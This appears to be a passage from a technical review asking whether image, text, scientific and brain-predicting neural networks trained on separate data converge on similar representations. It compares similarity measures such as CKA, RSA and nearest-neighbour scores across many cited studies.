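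Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, found a related effect in text. They trained 40 language models with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages, and tested whether the second language changed how a model represents English concepts.

They rotated each pair of models into alignment using 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. Let p(w) be the position of a concept w along one contrast in the first model, and q(w) its position in the second. The disagreement between the models on that contrast is

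D = average over w of |p(w) − q(w)|

Two English-only models with different random starts also disagree somewhat. Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted that amount and reported the excess.

| What the researchers matched | Same English documents | Separate English documents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total amount of training | 0.53 | 0.32 |

These are medians over the eight languages. All 32 individual values were above zero, though some were very uncertain. Whether the models had trained on the same English documents made no consistent difference.

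Different second languages could shift the same concept in opposite directions. This counts against the idea that any additional text about the world brings a model closer to a single representation. However, the models were small, the bilingual ones were trained on about 50 million words or word pieces of English, and the Platonic hypothesis concerns what happens with scale. Each bilingual condition also had only one training run, so some of the shifts in individual concepts could be due to chance.

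The size of the effect is hard to judge from D alone because D depends on the scale of the activations. Another measure, based on each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, exceeded ordinary variation by only 0.015 on average. A second language may therefore move concepts along particular contrasts while leaving their nearest neighbours mostly unchanged.

### What separate corpora still have in common

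Foreign text in a supposedly monolingual corpus could make two models alike. Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines from each Goldfish corpus with a program that identifies languages. In the eight main languages other than English, at most 0.1 per cent of the lines were English. At that rate, the largest corpora would contain about 1 megabyte of English, less than the smallest amount of text any of the models trained on. The Swahili corpus had more English, at 1.5 per cent.

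This check cannot detect translations. A Hindi article translated from English is still in Hindi, but it gives the Hindi model content that the English model may also have received. Leino and Tiedemann (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*. They trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on English and Finnish text, of which between 0 and 5 per cent was sentences placed next to their translations. The two languages ended up about equally well aligned in all four models.

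Their result is only partly reassuring, because each model learned both languages with one set of parameters, which may encourage alignment by itself. All four models, including the one with no translation pairs, also took at least 5 per cent of their text from the same collections of translations. The model without pairs may therefore have received both versions of many sentences, though not side by side. The experiment mainly tests whether pairing matters, and the effect of translated content remains unknown.

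Names and numerals also link languages, since "Paris" and "DNA" look the same in many of them. Wu and colleagues tested how much this matters in models trained on two languages at once. They added a language label to every word, so that "Paris" in English and "Paris" in French became unrelated symbols. The models learned tasks in English and then performed them in the other language, and the labels lowered their scores by only 1 to 2 points. The labels hide the shared spelling, but both corpora still mention Paris alongside France and the Seine. Separate Goldfish models are similar, because each learns its own vector for "Paris" from a random start. Names could therefore make these models alike only through the contexts they appear in.

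Corpora also overlap in subject matter. Wu and colleagues tested whether this matters by taking the English text from Wikipedia and the other language's text from the general web. Scores fell by 1.4 points on a test of reasoning about sentences, 2.5 on grammatical analysis and 6.2 on recognising names. The last figure may be inflated, because most of the name tests used text from Wikipedia. A close match in subject matter is evidently not essential for models that learn two languages together, but nobody has repeated the test with separately trained models.

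Even web pages on unrelated subjects are written by people, and Zada and colleagues point out that communities that speak different languages have similar needs, goals and social structures. Writers everywhere mention parents, meals and money, and rarely describe how the gravel on a path is arranged. So the corpora may describe the world similarly partly because people choose the same parts of it to write about. The test sentences are also selected, since they contain only what a translator could express in both languages. *The Little Prince* is a particularly favourable case because it is a children's book and its professional translators set out to preserve its meaning.

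### A common world or a common objective

If networks trained on separate data converge, the cause can't be that they memorised or imitated the same examples. Two other explanations remain, and both predict the same result for the Goldfish models. The corpora may describe the same world, whose structure each model recovers. Alternatively, similar transformers may learn similar representations because next-word prediction requires them in any human language.

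Balestriero and LeCun showed that the representations of ideal next-word predictors can differ by any invertible linear map, so the objective alone doesn't determine their geometry. Yet a rotation was enough to match most sentences between Goldfish models. Their common architecture or training method may have further limited how they could differ. When Doshi and colleagues kept the objective and architecture the same but gave two artificial languages fewer rules in common, the models trained on them became less alike, so at least in that setting the objective was not sufficient without common structure in the data.

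The same experiment is impossible with natural languages, because speakers of every human language live in the same world. Comparing close and distant languages is a poor substitute, since syntax, geography and culture vary together.

These studies also cannot show whether breadth of goals matters. Predicting general text is about equally broad in French and in Hindi, so breadth hardly varies between Goldfish models in different languages. It may vary with corpus size, but a larger corpus both gives a model better estimates of the regularities that all the corpora contain and adds new kinds of text to predict. The common-world account and the multitask scaling hypothesis would therefore both predict the rise in similarity from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Separating them would require corpora of equal size, some confined to one narrow subject and others covering many.

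## Comparing networks trained on images with networks trained on text

French and Hindi language models train on different data, but both train on text and predict the next word. An image network and a language model usually have different objectives too, and they share no training examples if the image network was trained without captions. If they still represent the same things similarly, neither shared examples nor the grammar of human languages can explain the similarity. This comparison is the best-known evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but researchers disagree about how much it proves.

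### Wikipedia images and their captions

Huh and colleagues fed 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models, then measured alignment with mutual nearest-neighbour scores (k = 10). Language models that predicted web text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also aligned more closely with the language models.

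CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, aligned better than vision models that learned from pictures alone. It lost some of this advantage after further training to classify ImageNet photographs, so changing a network's objective can reduce its alignment.

All the scores were low, however. The highest was about 0.16 out of 1, which means that an image and its caption shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten neighbours. That score is well above chance (about 0.01), but Huh and colleagues left open whether its distance from 1 was due to noise or to a real difference between the networks.

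One possible reason for the gap is that a caption omits most of what a photograph shows. Researchers tested this by using a language model to shorten very detailed descriptions of photographs to various lengths. Alignment was better with longer descriptions.

### From a thousand pairs to fifteen million

With only 1,024 items to choose from, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. They mainly compared DINOv2, a vision model that learns without labels or captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA-3B.

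| Collection searched | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million web pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Scores between networks of the same modality did not collapse in this way. They stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA, two sizes of DINOv2, and DINOv2 compared with the image half of CLIP. These scores at most halved as the collection grew, while the image–text score for the single nearest neighbour fell by a factor of about 50.

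Suppose, for example, that one photograph in a hundred shows a dog, and that both networks group all the dogs together but arrange them in unrelated ways. In a collection of 1,000, each dog's nine nearest neighbours in both networks are the other nine dogs, so the score with k = 9 is 1. In a collection of a million there are 10,000 dogs. A dog's nine nearest neighbours might be dogs in the same pose in the image network and dogs of the same breed in the language model. If the two sets are unrelated, the expected score is 9/9,999, or about 0.0009. With k = 9,999, each dog's neighbours in both networks are all the other dogs, and the score is 1 again.

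The real networks behaved similarly. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1 per cent of the collection as it grew, the image–text score remained stable. The original setting of 10 neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so it mostly tested whether the networks agree on broad categories.

The trend with language skill also depends on k. Among a million pairs, it disappeared when k was 10 and returned when k was 1 per cent of the collection. Stronger language models therefore match vision models more closely on broad groups, but there is no sign that they do so on fine distinctions.

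Koepke and colleagues ruled out several other causes of the collapse. The score still fell when they reselected the best pair of layers for each collection size, and when they used larger models or models from other families. It also fell when they replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words written by Gemini, although these raised the scores overall. Comparisons of text with video and of text with sound, each on up to 100,000 pairs, showed the same pattern.

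Agreement relative to chance rises as the collection grows, as it did in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A score of 0.008 among 15 million pairs is about 12,000 times chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that two identical representations would have the same neighbours in a collection of any size. Image and text networks do have something in common, as the comparison with chance shows, but comparing them with same-modality pairs shows that their representations are far from identical.

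### Many captions for one picture

The Wikipedia test also assumes that each image has one caption and each caption one image. Koepke and colleagues relaxed this assumption using photographs with 11 computer-written captions each, and captions with 12 computer-made images each. The score with k = 10 fell from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions, and from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images.

Most of this drop comes from how the score works. If twelve images illustrate one caption, an image's nearest neighbours are likely to be the other eleven. The caption cannot be its own neighbour, so its nearest neighbours in the language model are captions of different scenes, and the score counts this as disagreement. CKA and RSA hardly changed on the same data, so Koepke and colleagues treat the result as a limitation of the neighbour score. Large web collections also contain near-repeats like these,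 which may explain part of the fall from 0.135 to 0.008, even though the researchers removed duplicates first.

### Stronger language models

Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models with the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs to check whether alignment keeps rising as the models improve. They used the 19 models from the 2024 study to fit a straight line that predicts alignment with DINOv2 from performance on a benchmark, then applied the line to 36 newer models. In the table, an R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the line does no better than guessing the newer models' average alignment, and a negative value means it does worse.

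| Benchmark | R², original models | R², newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

On the four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the newer models' alignment levelled off or fell instead of following the line. The same was true of recent models trained only to predict the next word, so later training to follow instructions is not the cause. However, the vision models in this test did not improve, and an older vision model could limit the alignment.

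*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that poor captions hide the trend. The study compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model. On the short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between MMLU score and alignment was 0.46. On DOCCI, a set of photographs with long, careful descriptions written by people, it was 0.66. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of a description appears to matter more than its length. Alignment also correlated with scores on ARC, a science test, at 0.73, but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test. Herbst and colleagues suggest that answering science questions draws on knowledge about the world that pictures also convey, whereas mathematics depends on it less.

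The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Koepke and colleagues tested whether a trend line fitted to older models predicts newer ones, while Herbst and colleagues measured a correlation across old and new models together. That correlation could still be positive if alignment rose with the older models and then levelled off. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs with k = 10, so their trend concerns broad categories. They do show, however, that the Wikipedia captions are a poor basis for deciding whether alignment has stopped rising.

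### Broad agreement and fine disagreement

To find out what vision and language models agree on, Koepke and colleagues compared them using ImageNet photographs and captions written by Gemini. They took the agreement between vision models as the ceiling. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of this ceiling when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA.

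The two measures give different scores because CKA gives most weight to the few directions along which representations vary most. Suppose two networks share three directions, each with a variance of 10, and each network also has 70 directions of its own, each with a variance of 1. The shared directions hold only 30 per cent of the total variance. But CKA depends on squared variances, so they contribute 3 × 10² = 300 to a total of 300 + 70 × 1² = 370, and the score is 0.81. RSA, by contrast, counts every comparison between two distances equally. Many distances are nearly tied, so low-variance directions can determine which is larger.

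The real networks were close to this example. Koepke and colleagues started with only the strongest directions in DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA and gradually added the others. RSA peaked at 0.75 with three directions, which held about 30 per cent of each network's variance and 80 per cent of the weight in CKA. As the rest were added, RSA fell to 0.55, while CKA fell by only 0.01. Adding the weaker directions barely reduced the agreement between two vision models or between two language models, so these directions were not just noise, and each modality evidently has consistent fine structure of its own.

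The networks have more in common than these three directions contain. Herbst and colleagues found that agreement on nearest neighbours required about 100 of a language model's thousands of directions, and collapsed when they kept far fewer. Identifying which items are neighbours within a broad group takes more detail than telling the groups apart.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks agree on categories but differ in how they organise the items within them. One of their results, from ImageNet, does not fit this neatly. When they calculated RSA separately within each category, image–text agreement was 77 to 85 per cent of the vision ceiling, higher than for the whole collection. When they averaged each category into a single point and compared the categories, agreement was 0.79, about 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Fewer than one in a thousand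 pairs in the whole collection come from the same category, so the low overall figure mainly reflects distances between individual photographs of different things, such as a particular spaniel and a particular truck. Averaging removes much of this disagreement, but the ImageNet figures do not show that agreement declines steadily as distinctions become finer.

### The case for the original hypothesis

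The best reply on behalf of Huh and colleagues is that image and text networks receive different information. In these tests, two vision models receive the same photograph and two language models receive the same caption, so each pair can match on details that are missing from the other modality's input. Scores between models of the same modality are therefore too strict a standard for a vision model and a language model, even if both have learned the same things about the world.

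Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, estimates how much a single caption lowers the score. Different people describe a scene differently, so a language model's representation of one caption contains a part common to all descriptions of the scene and a part peculiar to that caption. For a photograph and one caption,

observed CKA = CKA* × A

where CKA* is the alignment between the photograph's representation and the average representation of all the captions people might write for it. A, which lies between 0 and 1, is the reliability of one caption. If CKA* were 0.50 and A were 0.60, the observed score would be 0.30.

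The two factors can be estimated from as few as two captions per scene. Kutlu tested the method on video clips with 20 captions each, using a similar factor to account for differences between frames of the same clip. Predictions from two captions came within 0.004 of the CKA observed after averaging 6, 12 or 18. The correction also changed which models appeared most aligned. A sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored higher than every 7-billion-parameter language model on single captions, but on the video clips it fell behind the Pythia language models after correction. In the Pythia family, observed alignment declined with size, largely because the larger models' representations varied more between captions.

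This is a good reason to distrust comparisons based on one caption per image, but it does not support the stronger claim that image and text networks have the same representation. The correction applies only to linear CKA, the measure on which the networks already agree best. Koepke and colleagues also found that longer captions stopped improving agreement at 100 to 250 words, when it was still well below the ceiling. If missing information were the only obstacle, 500 words should have helped more than 250, unless the extra words did little to distinguish one photograph from another.

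Herbst and colleagues found that, on good captions, separately trained vision and language models had neighbour scores above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. Some of these pairs scored higher than the image and text halves of CLIP, which were trained specifically to match pictures with captions. A score of 0.3 is therefore better than it looks, at least in a collection of 1,024 items.

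The hypothesis also predicts that the score will rise as both kinds of network get better. A low score today therefore does not refute it, but a lack of improvement over time, as the networks get better, would count against it. Balestriero and LeCun think that progress will depend on which inputs an objective treats as matching, and not on scale alone. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes one of the proofs behind their account.

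### Translation without matching examples

Every comparison so far relies on knowing which caption belongs to which image. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried to translate between networks without such pairs. They worked with text encoders, which turn a passage into a single vector called an embedding. They took embeddings of a million passages from each encoder, with no passage in both sets.

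Their program, vec2vec, learns to convert one encoder's embeddings into the other's. During training, a second network learns to distinguish converted embeddings from real ones, and vec2vec adjusts until the second network can't. With this training alone, vec2vec could still convert the embedding of a passage about dogs into a realistic embedding of a passage about tax. Jha and colleagues therefore also required that converting an embedding there and back reproduce the original, and that conversion preserve the relations between passages. They then tested whether the converted embedding of a new passage was closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 others.

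| Translation | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Between text encoders built on different base models | 82–100% |
| From a text encoder to CLIP | 0–35% |
| From CLIP to a text encoder | 0–72% |

The first row is impressive, since guessing would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts. It shows that the overall shape of the two sets of embeddings is enough to match their points. But Jha and colleagues state their hypothesis only for networks with the same objective and modality, and both sets of passages came from the same source. Three of the encoders had also started from the same base model, BERT, and their embeddings matched in at least 99 per cent of cases without translation, so those encoders were hardly independent.

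The CLIP results are weaker. Although CLIP was trained partly on images, it encoded only text in this test, like the other models. Translating between text and images without paired examples is harder still, and Koepke and colleagues note that it has worked only in restricted settings, such as collections with a hundred categories.

### Directions between inputs

Shang and colleagues argue that nearest neighbours are the wrong thing to compare. Two networks might place individual items differently but agree on the direction from one item to another. They compared 25 vision models and 19 language models on photographs with captions. They reduced each representation to 500 dimensions, rescaled it so that every direction had the same variance, and used 10,000 matched items to find the rotation that best aligned each pair of models. On new items i and j, they measured

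cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ)

where a and b are the aligned representations in the two models. The value is 1 if the direction from j to i is the same in both and 0 if the directions are at right angles.

| Models compared | Individual items | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| A vision model and a language model | 0.31 | 0.49 |

A concept here is the average over many examples of a category, such as all the pictures of dogs. Untrained networks scored close to zero. CLIP's training on captions does not explain the image–text result, because Llama 3's agreement with DINO, which uses no captions, was almost as high (0.306) as its agreement with CLIP (0.311).

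A cosine of 0.31 corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees, and 0.49 to about 61. Unrelated directions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so the agreement is real but far from complete. It is also higher for averages than for individual items, as in the ImageNet study. Shang and colleagues chose their pairs of items at random, so most pairs contained quite different things. Two networks could have similar directions from dogs to bridges and still arrange the dogs completely differently. Shang and colleagues did not calculate neighbour scores or CKA, and they suggest testing pairs within one category next. Until someone does this, their result adds to the evidence of broad agreement without contradicting Koepke and colleagues.

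Shang and colleagues also acknowledge that today's large models cannot have completely independent training data. The language models are trained on many of the same web pages, books and code, and several vision models on overlapping collections of web images. The researchers argue that image–text comparisons largely avoid this problem, because direct overlap between photographs and sentences is minimal. But they accept that nobody has yet fully separated the effect of shared data from that of shared world structure.

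### What a change of modality leaves in place

Comparing an image network with a language model has two advantages over comparing networks within one modality. Any similarity cannot come from memorising the same files, and it is unlikely to come from surface features of the test inputs. In Balestriero and LeCun's experiment, an untrained text network scored 0.010 against a trained image network, exactly the score expected by chance.

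Other common influences remain, starting with the captions, which limit the test to what people both see and think worth mentioning. Agreement on captioned photographs is therefore weak evidence about the large parts of each network that represent things the other modality cannot express. Captions written by Gemini have the same limitation, because Gemini learned from human text and images.

Photographs and text also come from the same websites. A vision model may train on the pictures from a web page about a wedding while a language model trains on the page's sentences. The two networks then share no training files, but they have learned about the same event, selected by the same person. Koepke and colleagues expect overlapping internet data to produce broad agreement on categories.

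People photograph and write about many of the same subjects, even on unrelated websites, just as authors in different languages do. Two networks could both represent dogs as a large, distinct group because dogs matter to people. Vision models trained on labels have an additional link to language, because someone chose which nouns to use as categories. A network trained on images from cameras that nobody aimed might group things differently.

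The models in these comparisons also don't differ much in how broad their goals are. The vision and language models that align best are general-purpose, and many of each kind are transformers. A stronger language model that aligns better with vision models may have learned more about the world, learned to do more things, or both.

### Molecules, materials and proteins

Chemistry allows a comparison that doesn't need human-written captions. A molecule can be written as a string of symbols (ethanol is "CCO") or as a list of its atoms' positions in space. Fixed rules produce the string, so it doesn't depend on what an observer found interesting. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, using a version of CKA that counts only near neighbours.

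Models that read strings and models that read atomic positions aligned less well with each other than models with the same kind of input did, but their alignment still exceeded the highest values that Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language. The small molecules in this test were close to their most stable shapes, so the strings contained most of the information in the positions. This supports the view that missing information lowers the image–text scores, although the models and test inputs also differ in many other ways.

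Models that read a protein's amino acid sequence and models that read its folded structure aligned nearly twice as well as the best pairs of models for small molecules. One biological reason is that the sequence largely determines how a protein folds. But the models include both sequence and structure versions of ESM3 and ProstT5, so some of these pairs may not be independently trained.

Among models of materials, those that predicted energy more accurately also had representations more similar to the best model's. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are converging on a common representation of physical reality. However, these models all had closely related objectives, and many had trained on the same simulated materials.

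On familiar materials, models with different architectures but the same training set were more alike than models with the same architecture but different training sets. On molecules unlike those in training, the reverse was true. Nearly all the models represented these unfamiliar molecules similarly but predicted their energies badly. They were alike here because they all lacked the same information, so agreement between networks does not by itself show that they have found the structure of the world.

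## Studies of how the training diet affects the match with brains

We can treat a brain as one more separately trained network. It learned from a lifetime of seeing, not from ImageNet, so shared training data cannot explain why an image network would resemble it. Neuroscientists have therefore studied why some networks match the brain better than others. The best-known answer is the training diet, meaning the content and size of the set of inputs a network trained on. The studies behind this answer measured how well networks predict brain activity, not how similar the networks are to one another, though researchers often cite them as evidence that data matters more than the objective.

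### Predicting a brain from a network

In a typical study, people look at photographs while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to blood flow in each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. The researchers feed the same photographs to a network and look for weights that turn the activations of one layer into the voxel's response. If z(x) is the vector of activations for photograph x,

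predicted response = w · z(x) + b

The usual method, ridge regression, finds the w and b that minimise

Σₓ (measured response − predicted response)² + α‖w‖²

where α penalises large weights, so that the fit relies less on chance patterns in the data. The researchers then predict the responses to photographs left out of the fit. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, often divided by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows.

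Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, also used the fitted voxels to predict the response patterns of a whole brain region, then compared the distances between the predicted patterns with those between the measured ones. This resembles RSA, except that the regression has already reweighted the network's units to fit the brain data.

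### Architecture, objective and diet

The main source for the claim about training diet is Conwell, Prince and colleagues' *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (2024). They chose 224 vision networks and compared groups that differed in one property while holding other factors constant. They ran more than 1.8 billion regressions and about 50,000 representational similarity analyses.

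| What differs | Example | Effect on brain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Convolutional networks and transformers | Almost none |
| Objective | Contrastive learning from images alone, and learning to match images with text | Almost none |
| Diet | Different collections of training images | The largest and most consistent |

*System identification of neural systems* (2023) supports the result for architecture. It compared networks with recordings from macaque monkeys and found that very different architectures scored almost equally after training on ImageNet. The exception was a family of networks designed to imitate the primary visual cortex (V1), which predicted V1 better than the others.

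The effect of the objective depends more on which objectives are compared. In an earlier study of 72 networks and 16 brain regions, *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, Conwell et al. (2021) also found that architecture mattered little, but reported "clear effects" of the task. Networks trained to categorise images or to learn without labels predicted the brain relatively well. Konkle and Alvarez describe a similar result in monkeys by Zhuang and colleagues, in which contrastive networks predicted neurons as well as classifiers did, and better than networks trained to reconstruct images, predict the next video frame, estimate depth or add colour. The two objectives in the table are both general-purpose, so their near-equal scores are weak evidence about narrower ones.

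The objective can also affect the match when the photographs stay the same. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025) trained networks to convert pictures into the embeddings of a large language model. These networks matched higher visual areas better than networks trained to name the categories in the same pictures. The study used RSA without fitting any weights, so there was no regression to compensate for differences between the networks. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) compared networks with the same architecture and diet. Networks trained adversarially (on images altered to mislead them) predicted V1 and the next area, V2, better than networks given standard training.

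*Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) compared a network trained to categorise objects with one trained on randomly assigned labels. The second network still predicted V1 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a high-level area for recognising objects, but not two areas in the parietal lobe that the first network predicted. Reproducing the whole match therefore depended partly on what the network had to learn about the pictures.

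### One network on several diets

Konkle and Alvarez tested diet more directly by training the same kind of network on different image sets. They used no labels, so changing the images did not also change a list of categories to be learned. The network received five altered copies of each picture, such as crops or recoloured versions, and learned to represent these copies similarly to one another and differently from other recently seen pictures.

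In one study, researchers trained networks on ImageNet, a second set of object images, a set of scenes, a set of faces, and two mixtures of all three. They then tested the networks against two sets of brain scans. One came from seven people who saw eight items at five orientations, and the other from ten people who saw 72 inanimate objects.

The training diet had "very little effect". The other networks' correlations with the brain differed from the ImageNet network's by less than 0.044 on average, and the largest drop was 0.202. Only the network trained on faces was clearly worse at predicting how higher visual areas responded to the rotated items. For the 72 inanimate objects, even this network matched the ImageNet network in the most anterior region tested.

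This appears to conflict with the 2024 study, which Konkle and Alvarez co-authored. The two findings could both be right, because if architecture and objective make almost no difference, diet can have the largest effect even if that effect is small. The earlier study may also have missed small differences, since it covered far fewer networks and used only 40 and 72 test images.

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) changed the content of the diet much more drastically. They trained three copies of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels, on 10 million images each. One received ordinary photographs from sources such as Instagram and street views, one satellite images, and one microscope images of cells. The architecture, amount of data and length of training were the same.

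Training helped all three networks predict brain activity better, although two had learned from pictures unlike anything people normally see. Raugel and colleagues suggest that the three kinds of image share low-level statistics, which are enough to produce early visual representations. The network trained on ordinary photographs predicted brain activity best, both in V1 and in a region of the prefrontal cortex.

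They suggest that ordinary photographs have an advantage because they resemble what human brains have learned from. Another possible reason is that the people in the scanner were also looking at ordinary photographs. The networks trained on satellite and cell images were tested on images unlike those they were trained on, which could lower their scores even if they had learned equally useful features. Scanning people while they look at satellite images would help separate these explanations.

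Studies that use labelled image sets have a further difficulty, because changing the images usually changes the labels too. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, built ecoset, a set of 1.5 million images in 565 categories. They chose the categories using word statistics and people's ratings of how concrete the words are, to reflect what matters to humans. Networks trained on ecoset were better models of higher visual cortex, but they were trained on different categories as well as different images.

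*How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024) compared four training sets in each of two architectures. Models trained on ImageNet, which has about a million images, predicted neural responses better than those trained on 1.8 million scenes, 400 million captioned images or 3.5 billion Instagram images. Evidently, more training images do not always improve the predictions. But the models trained on captioned images were CLIP models, whose objective differs from a classifier's, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the images.

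A network may also need fewer pictures of a subject than one would expect. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* trained networks directly on the responses of brain regions that prefer one category, such as faces or words, and removed that category from the training images. The networks still mostly responded more to the missing category than to others. Features useful for one kind of object can evidently develop from pictures of others, which may be why most of Konkle and Alvarez's diets worked about equally well.

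### Six hundred networks trained for comparison

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions to avoid relying on published ones. They varied the architecture, the network's size and the number of images per category, training mainly on ImageNet and ecoset. They then used linear regression to predict recordings from four visual areas in macaques.

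Larger networks and more data improved the predictions, but the gains levelled off. The fitted curve was

S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

where S is the score, with 1 the highest possible, and C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10 trillion operations. According to this curve, S is 0.35 when C is 10,000, 0.42 when C is a million and 0.45 when C is 100 million. Each hundredfold increase in computation therefore adds less than the one before. The networks' errors in recognising objects, by contrast, became steadily more like those of primates, with no sign of a limit.

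Adding training data helped more than adding parameters. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the best way to use more computation, C, is to increase the number of training samples in proportion to C^0.7 and the number of parameters in proportion to C^0.3. Ten times as much computation would then mean about five times as many samples and twice as many parameters.

The content of the training data mattered mainly when it was narrow. The estimated limits for ImageNet and ecoset were nearly equal (0.46 and 0.48). Networks trained on scenes from Places365 fell below the curve for these general collections, and training on handwritten digits barely improved the predictions.

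Architecture made a large difference at first. Convolutional networks predicted the recordings fairly well even before training, whereas transformers needed much more data to catch up. With enough training, the architectures reached similar scores, as did networks trained with labels and those trained with either of two label-free objectives. The finding that architecture and objective make little difference therefore applies best to well-trained networks.

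Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, found the same levelling-off across eight datasets, including human brain scans and electrical recordings as well as data from macaques. The gaps between architectures again shrank with scale. Widely used networks such as DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP reached comparable scores despite large differences in size and training data.

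Using more brain data to fit the regression improved the score the most. This does not change the network, so a higher score only means that the researchers have found better regression weights. The type of fit also mattered. On one set of macaque recordings, replacing the linear fit with a more flexible one that was partly shared between animals raised the average score from 0.80 to 0.85.

Gokce and colleagues suggest that scaling pushes networks towards a "common representational regime". This would be important evidence for convergence, but equal brain scores are not enough to show that this happens.

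### What a flexible fit can hide

Conwell and colleagues report that many networks predicted the brain about equally well "despite clear variation in their underlying representations". They suggest that the standard methods for linking networks to brains may be too flexible.

The earlier example of the dog, wolf, car and bus shows how this can happen. Network A gives more weight to the kind of thing, and network B gives more weight to its size. Suppose each item appears once on a light background and once on a dark one. Networks A and B do not represent the background, but another network, D, has a third unit that is 10 for light and −10 for dark. A voxel responds equally to kind and size but not to the background.

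| Item on a light background | Voxel's response | Network A | Network B | Network D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1, 10) |
| Wolf | 0 | (2, −1) | (1, −2) | (2, −1, 10) |
| Car | 0 | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1, 10) |
| Bus | −2 | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) | (−2, −1, 10) |
| Weights found by regression | | 0.5 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5, 1 and 0 |

All three networks predict the voxel perfectly. For the dog, network A gives 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, network B gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and network D gives the same as A because the regression gives D's third unit zero weight. But the CKA is 0.47 between A and B, and only 0.04 between A and D. The nearest neighbour of the dog on a light background is the dog on a dark background in A, but the wolf on a light background in D.

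The regression, like the stitching layer in Lenc and Vedaldi's hybrids, mainly tests whether the network contains the right information in a form that a linear map can use. It does not penalise a network for also representing other information, even if that information greatly affects the distances between inputs.

Konkle and Alvarez encountered this problem in their own data. In early visual areas, untrained networks predicted the brain about as well as trained ones. The untrained networks' predicted distances were close to zero, but the small differences among them agreed with the brain, and the fitting procedure amplified those differences. The fitting also hid an effect of the training objective. When people viewed the rotated items, a network trained on category labels matched the most anterior region better than the label-free networks did, but only without the fitting.

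*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) measured how much a more flexible mapping between networks and brains can improve the match. The researchers used networks to predict a person's brain response to each of 515 new images, then checked whether the closest actual response belonged to the right image. The best result was 29 per cent correct with a mapping that was essentially a rotation, and 51 per cent with ridge regression, which is more flexible. A different method correctly matched one person's brain responses to another's 82 per cent of the time.

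Flexible fits are also worse at telling networks apart. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 ImageNet-trained networks from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. It calculated how much more similar networks were within a family than between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Measure | What it may adjust | Separation between families |
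|---|---|---|
| RSA | Nothing | 3.95 |
| Soft matching | Which units correspond | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotation | 3.03 |
| Linear prediction | Any linear map | 2.02 |

Networks trained on the same data therefore still have representations that differ by architecture and objective, and linear prediction is the measure least able to detect these differences. This comparison of measures assumes that families of networks should differ. If some have converged, a measure that separates them less could be more accurate.

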